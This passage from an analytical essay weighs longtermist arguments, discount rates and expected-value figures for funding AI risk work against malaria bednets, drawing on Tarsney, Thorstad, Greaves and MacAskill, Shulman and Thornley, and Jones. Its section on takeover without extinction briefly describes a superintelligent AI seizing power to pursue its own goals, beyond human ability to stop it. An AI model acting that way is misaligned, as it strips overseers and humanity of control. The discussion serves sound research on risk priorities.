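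Tarsney next allows for uncertainty about the rate and about space settlement. He assigns a probability of one in a thousand to settlement and, if it happens, a probability of one in a thousand to a rate of one in a million or lower. These two small probabilities are enough to make preventing extinction at least 47 times as valuable as public health, even with his low estimate of the money's effect. As in the two-risk example, nearly all the value comes from an unlikely safe future. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism holds if we are willing to maximise expected value, but may depend on minuscule probabilities.

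### If the danger never passes

In *High Risk, Low Reward*, David Thorstad, one of the editors of the Oxford volume, argues that the more dangerous the world is, the less valuable it is to reduce the danger, contrary to what people often assume. He uses a 20% risk of catastrophe this century as an illustration.

In a simple model, every century carries a 20% risk of civilisation ending, and the value of the future is the expected number of centuries civilisation survives. If it gets through this century, it can expect to survive five in all, counting this one. Because it has a 20% chance of failing now, the future is worth four centuries. Eliminating this century's risk would raise that to five, a gain of one century, or ten billion lives. If the risk were 2% in every century, eliminating it for this one would raise the value from 49 to 50, the same gain. But lowering this century's risk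 by one percentage point is worth only a tenth as much in the more dangerous world, because civilisation will probably end soon anyway.

Preventing extinction is worth much more if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, eliminating this century's risk is worth 2,000 centuries of human existence. Thorstad accepts that this "time of perils" hypothesis could support the claim that preventing extinction has enormous value, but he doubts that the hypothesis is true. Barrett and Schmidt agree that concern for the next millions or billions of years arguably depends on the hypothesis.

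People who expect the future to be safe usually argue that we will settle other planets and invent better defences. Tarsney replies that settlements in space would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but much less from engineered pathogens or hostile AI. Most of the risks that worry people today were also unimaginable a century ago, so new ones may replace those we overcome. This is a good reason to doubt any confident forecast of safety, but not to be certain that danger will stay at the same level for a million years.

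*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that even a constant extinction risk may be well below Stern's figure of 0.1% a year. Ng thinks that figure is at least ten times too high. If we give equal credence to 0.1% and 0.01%, expected survival is 5,500 years, compared with 1,000 years at 0.1% and the million years in the restricted estimate. The reply also quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to consider humanity either very likely or very unlikely to last a billion years. The possibility of lasting that long raises the estimate far more. Even a 1% chance of it, which Greaves and MacAskill assumed in 2019, gives 10^15 expected lives at present population levels.

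The economist Tyler Cowen expects humanity to survive for much less time. Barrett and Schmidt attribute to him the view that extinction is likely enough for us to think mainly about the next few thousand years, and on the Dwarkesh Podcast he recalled a half-joking estimate of only 700 or 800 years. An expected survival of 750 years corresponds to a constant extinction risk of about 0.13% a year. Welfare after the first century would then still be worth about seven times the welfare within it, but that is too little for tiny reductions in risk to be the best use of money. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, pandemic spending with that horizon would save less than a thousandth as many lives as bednets.

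Cowen's main worry is nuclear war, which he grants is unlikely to kill everyone. Unlike extinction, a war that humanity survived would leave people who could recover and benefit from what we do now. So even someone who shares his fears about war should use a lower rate for extinction.

### Small chances of vast futures

If someone claims that the risk will stay high, a longtermist can always reply that there is some chance it will not. But the argument may then rest on improbable futures, which Greaves and MacAskill regard as one of the most plausible ways for it to fail. They imagine a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die. Philosophers call a decision theory "fanatical"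 if it always favours such gambles when the possible gain is large enough.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that the alternatives to fanaticism may be worse. Beckstead and Teruji Thomas consider a series of gambles that starts with a certain benefit. Each later gamble is very slightly less likely to succeed but offers a far larger prize. Someone who always moves to the next gamble ends up fanatical, preferring a tiny chance of an enormous prize to the certain benefit. To avoid this, one must at some point refuse a very slight drop in probability no matter how much larger the prize is, which also seems unreasonable.

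Greaves and MacAskill also argue that, for society as a whole, the probabilities of making a difference are not so small. It is sensible to wear a helmet for a 35-mile cycle ride, even though the risk of death is only about one in a million. They estimate that spending a billion dollars on AI safety has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. They concede that the reply is weaker for individuals, since a $10,000 donation might change the risk by only one in ten billion. They tentatively hold that our intuitions about such tiny probabilities are unreliable.

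But the helmet comparison covers only the chance that the spending prevents a catastrophe. The payoff is vast only if the future is vast too, so the two probabilities must be multiplied. If the low estimate rests on its one-in-a-billion chance that people fill the Solar System, the product is 10^-14, a hundred million times smaller than the cyclist's risk. In Tarsney's example, most of the value could depend on a combined probability of 10^-18 or less, though he thinks someone more optimistic about space settlement and the effect of the money could reasonably put it at 10^-8 or more.

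The restricted estimate is less exposed to the fanaticism objection, because a 1% credence in a very long future on Earth is enough to support it, and few people would call it fanatical to take a 1% chance seriously. Whether 1% is too high depends on how likely extinction risk is to eventually fall to a very low level and stay there.

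## What discounting does to the case for AI risk work

On the restricted estimate of 10^14 future lives, Greaves and MacAskill's case depends on work to reduce the risks of advanced AI, because further spending on asteroids or pandemics would save fewer lives than spending on bednets. A reader who distrusts the larger estimates therefore needs to know whether AI work would still do more good than bednets if later welfare counted for less.

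In their 2021 figures, Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction is at least 0.1% over the coming century, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Spending $1 billion would then lower the risk by one in 100,000, and spending $100 would lower it by 10^-12. With 10^14 lives to come, $100 does as much good as saving 100 lives, or 4,000 times as much as $100 of bednets. Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for such estimates. They meant 0.1% to be very cautious, since the experts they cite mostly put the risk at between 1% and 10%.

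### What remains after discounting

Greaves and MacAskill did not calculate what a positive rate of pure time preference (δ) would do to the 100 lives, but their assumptions are enough to do so. The restricted estimate amounts to 10^8 lives a year for a million years. If AI would otherwise end civilisation soon, the far-future benefit of $100, measured in lives at full weight, is

10^-12 × 10^8 × e^(-100δ) / δ.

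The factor for the first century is 1 - e^(-100δ) instead of e^(-100δ). The table gives both results for the 0.1% risk and for a risk of 10%, assuming that $1 billion still prevents 1% of catastrophes.

| δ per year | Far future, 0.1% risk | First century, 0.1% risk | Far future, 10% risk | First century, 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.010 | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.010 | 99 | 1.0 |
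| 0.1% | 0.090 | 0.0095 | 9.0 | 0.95 |
| 0.3% | 0.025 | 0.0086 | 2.5 | 0.86 |
| 1% | 0.0037 | 0.0063 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 1.5% | 0.0015 | 0.0052 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

Bednets save 0.025 lives per $100, so at a 0.1% risk, the far-future benefit of AI work falls below that of bednets when the discount rate δ is about 0.3% a year. This comparison somewhat favours bednets, because it doesn't discount the later years of a child saved today. A constant background risk would reduce the far-future benefit of AI work, because it adds to δ.

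The 2019 paper claims that the argument needs δ to be zero. One objection is that strong longtermism could still be true if δ were low enough, or if future welfare grew fast enough. These figures show that the first part of the objection is correct, since at 0.01% a year the far-future benefit of AI work is 40 times that of bednets. At 0.1% it is less than four times as large, which hardly meets the requirement that far-future benefits be much larger. But even a rate of 0.01% removes 99% of the far-future benefit.

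Moving to the low estimate of 10^18 lives would not help. That estimate assumes a one-in-a-billion chance that people fill the Solar System, which gives ten billion expected lives a century, the same as the restricted estimate. Its total is larger only because the Solar System would stay habitable for 10,000 times as long, and those extra years count for almost nothing at any positive discount rate in the table.

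Fast population growth could offset the discounting, but only if it came early. A one-in-a-million chance of a Solar System full of digital minds is enough to produce the main estimate of 10^24 lives. If this population appeared all at once in 1,000 years, $100 of AI work would be worth 4.5 lives, even at a δ of 1% and a catastrophe risk of 0.1%. If it appeared in 2,000 years, the same $100 would be worth 0.0002 lives. At these rates, AI work would do more good than bednets only if the expansion came within about 1,500 years, so this defence of strong longtermism depends on both a small probability and an early date.

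### How likely a catastrophe is, and how soon

The surveys behind the 2021 paper, from 2008 and 2018, both gave a median estimate of 5% for the risk. In a larger 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median chance of an outcome like human extinction was 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its method.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Their answers, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, depended heavily on how fast AI improves. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

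Paul Christiano expects the danger much sooner. He helped invent the training of AI from human feedback and joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, quoted in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". If development continues as fast as possible, he thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip". A week later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

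All of these figures are estimates. Shulman and Thornley mention in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, their chapter in the Oxford volume, that AI researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly when the questions were slightly reworded. The figures also cover different events, since a takeover might not kill a tenth of humanity, and a catastrophe that killed that many might not end civilisation. Still, 0.1% now looks like a very low estimate for the whole century, and 10% is a reasonable figure to test.

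### If the risk is 10%

At a 10% risk and a δ of 1%, spending $100 on AI risk work has a far-future benefit of 0.37 lives, about 15 times what the same money achieves through bednets. But the benefit within the first century is larger, at 0.63 lives. Clause (ii) of strong longtermism therefore fails, because it requires the far-future benefit to be much larger than the near-future one. AI risk work remains a far better use of the money than bednets, mainly because of its benefits to people in the next 100 years.

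The case can be made even without counting anyone born after today. About eight billion people are alive. If a catastrophe would kill them all, $100 spent on AI risk work saves 0.8 of them in expectation at a 10% risk, and 0.008 at a 0.1% risk, before any discount for delay. (These lives overlap with the first-century figures in the table, so adding the two would double-count.) The average person has fewer years left than a young child saved from malaria, but even half of 0.8 would be 16 times the figure for bednets. Without that halving, AI work matches bednets at a risk of about 0.3%. If a catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, the smallest toll the 2026 panel was asked about, $100 would still save 0.08 lives at a 10% risk.

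The date of the catastrophe affects how much of the benefit of preventing it falls in the near future. The table assumes that the catastrophe would otherwise happen almost at once. If it would happen in 50 years, preventing it adds nothing to the first 50, and at a δ of 1% the first-century benefit drops from 0.63 to 0.24 lives. The far-future benefit stays at 0.37, so the later in the century the catastrophe would come, the more the case for acting now depends on the far future. If Christiano is right about the next three years, nearly all of the first-century benefit remains and a discount for delay hardly matters. But money may achieve less in three years than in thirty, because research takes time, so the assumption that $1 billion prevents 1% of catastrophes may be too optimistic.

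Beard and Kaczmarek claim that pure time preference makes only a "relatively small and unimportant" difference to our obligation to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. They reason that discounting mainly weakens the case for making the future slightly better. Losing 0.01% of all welfare 100,000 years from now could equal losing half of today's welfare in absolute terms, and a discount lets us ignore that loss. Having no people in the future would be a large loss even in relative terms, so they think preventing it remains important. Discounting might even raise the priority of survival over other long-term aims, such as settling space as fast as possible.

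With a constant rate, the reduction is large. A δ of 1% cuts the total benefit of AI work, near and far, by a factor of 10,000. At a 0.1% risk, the work goes from 4,000 times as good as bednets to less than half as good. At a 10% risk, it is still 40 times as good, so AI work keeps its priority because enough people are at risk in the near future, which is not the reason Greaves and MacAskill give. Their claim is more plausible if the weight of later welfare levels off, as Mogensen and Lloyd think it should. If that weight never fell below 1/500, AI work would stay ahead of bednets even at the 0.1% risk.

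### Takeover without extinction

The future population could still be vast after an AI catastrophe, and in that case the harm would lie in how badly those lives went. Greaves and MacAskill describe two such scenarios. In one, a superintelligent AI seizes power and settles other star systems in pursuit of its own goals, perhaps with an enormous workforce of digital minds whose welfare matters morally. In the other, an authoritarian leader uses such an AI to dominate the world and later hands control to an AI successor with the same ideology.

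Christiano's warning is also about control. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and people can no longer stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but says a takeover would end human self-determination even if nobody did. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* likewise predicts that a large share of humanity would die but that extinction is unlikely. It adds that whether the expected share of deaths is 25% or 90% should make little difference to what we do. At a 10% risk of takeover, those shares correspond to 0.2 and 0.72 living people saved per $100, both far more than bednets save.

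Suppose instead that a takeover kills nobody but permanently makes every life a tenth worse, and that the risk is 10%. Without discounting, preventing this is worth 1,000 lives per $100 in the far future and only 0.1 in the first century. At a δ of 1%, it is worth 0.037 in the far future and 0.063 in the first century. The total is four times as good as bednets, compared with 40 times for preventing extinction. If the new rulers treated people well for a century before conditions got worse, preventing the takeover would be worth only 0.037 lives per $100. Someone who discounts the future therefore has a much weaker reason to worry about bad but survivable rule than about extinction, whereas for a longtermist the two may be similarly serious.

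### What a government would pay without longtermism

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and nuclear war (5%) to calculate a combined risk of at least 17% over a century. If that risk is spread evenly over the century, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

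They consider a ten-year programme against all three dangers that would cost the United States less than $400 billion, and they assume that it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The sum then runs as follows:

1. The programme saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, they are worth $1.27 trillion.
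3. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the highest rate in official American guidance, the benefit is $646 billion.

Americans already alive would receive about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, which alone exceeds the cost. The 7% social discount rate applies to money and is far above any δ considered so far, but over ten years it only halves the benefit. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more realistic, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

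The weak point is the figure of 0.1 percentage points, which they support mainly by saying that it seems a low bar. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the budget, so we can infer little from the result about AI work by itself. Passing this test is also much easier than being more cost-effective than bednets. The programme would save at least five million lives worldwide in expectation, at up to $80,000 each, while bednets save a life for $4,000. The programme passes because the American government values an American life at millions of dollars.

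Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis as the standard in politics. They think that voters would reject the sacrifices demanded by a policy based on the overwhelming value of future generations, and that cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. The main exception is spending that does little for people alive now, such as on refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. They suggest that governments fund such projects only as far as present citizens are willing to pay.

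The Stanford economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion about AI alone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. His baseline assumptions are:

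- the risk is 1% and materialises in ten years;
- spending can remove at most half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that half;
- a life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption;
- people discount their own future by about 1% a year and give no weight to future generations.

The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If people also give future generations a modest weight, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of GDP. Jones also ran the model ten million times with different assumptions, including risks between zero and 2%. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs, but it was zero in a third of them.

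The best level of spending is also zero if the risk is 0.1%, the figure in the 2021 longtermist paper, and Jones's other baseline assumptions hold. For people who care only about themselves, the expected loss of life is too small to justify spending even the first dollar. At that level of risk, whether AI work is worthwhile does depend on how much later generations count.

### More money and smaller returns

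The 2021 estimates also assumed that few people were funding the work. Greaves and MacAskill wrote that Open Philanthropy, the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, spent under $30 million a year on it. They called this neglect crucial to their argument and were unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

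Funding has since grown a great deal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $34 million in 2025, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* attributes 86% of it to AI. That AI share is about as much as Open Philanthropy's whole AI budget in 2020. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Longview, which advises large donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than double its 2024 figure. The bulletin projects roughly $350 million for 2026, based on the running total on Longview's website. Another funder, Macroscopic Ventures, plans to donate $100 million this year. These sums exclude AI companies' own spending on safety.

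Extra money usually does less good than the first money did, because funders choose the best projects first, but how much less is uncertain. If each further billion removes 1% of whatever risk remains, it takes about $69 billion to halve the benefit of an extra $100. A harsher assumption is that the benefit is inversely proportional to total spending. In that case, if spending has grown twentyfold since 2020, every figure in the table falls to a twentieth of its value. At a 0.1% risk without discounting, $100 would still save five lives. At a 10% risk and a δ of 1%, it would save 0.05 lives, only twice as many as bednets, and the far-future part alone would be less than bednets achieve. The rise in estimated risk from 0.1% to 10% more than makes up for the twentyfold loss, but for someone who discounts, AI risk work has little margin left over bednets.

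The largest disagreement is about how much the money would reduce the risk. On Jones's baseline assumptions, if GDP means American GDP, the first $1 billion would remove only about 0.0012% of the risk, roughly 1/800 of the 1% that Greaves and MacAskill assume. If spending is that ineffective and the risk is 10%, $100 would still be worth 12 lives without discounting, nearly 500 times as many as bednets save. At a δ of 1%, it would be worth 0.0012 lives, about a twentieth as many as bednets save. Jones chose his figure to describe spending of trillions of dollars, so it probably understates what the first few billion could do. But if AI risk is nearly that hard to reduce, AI risk work does more good than bednets only for someone who gives the far future close to its full weight.
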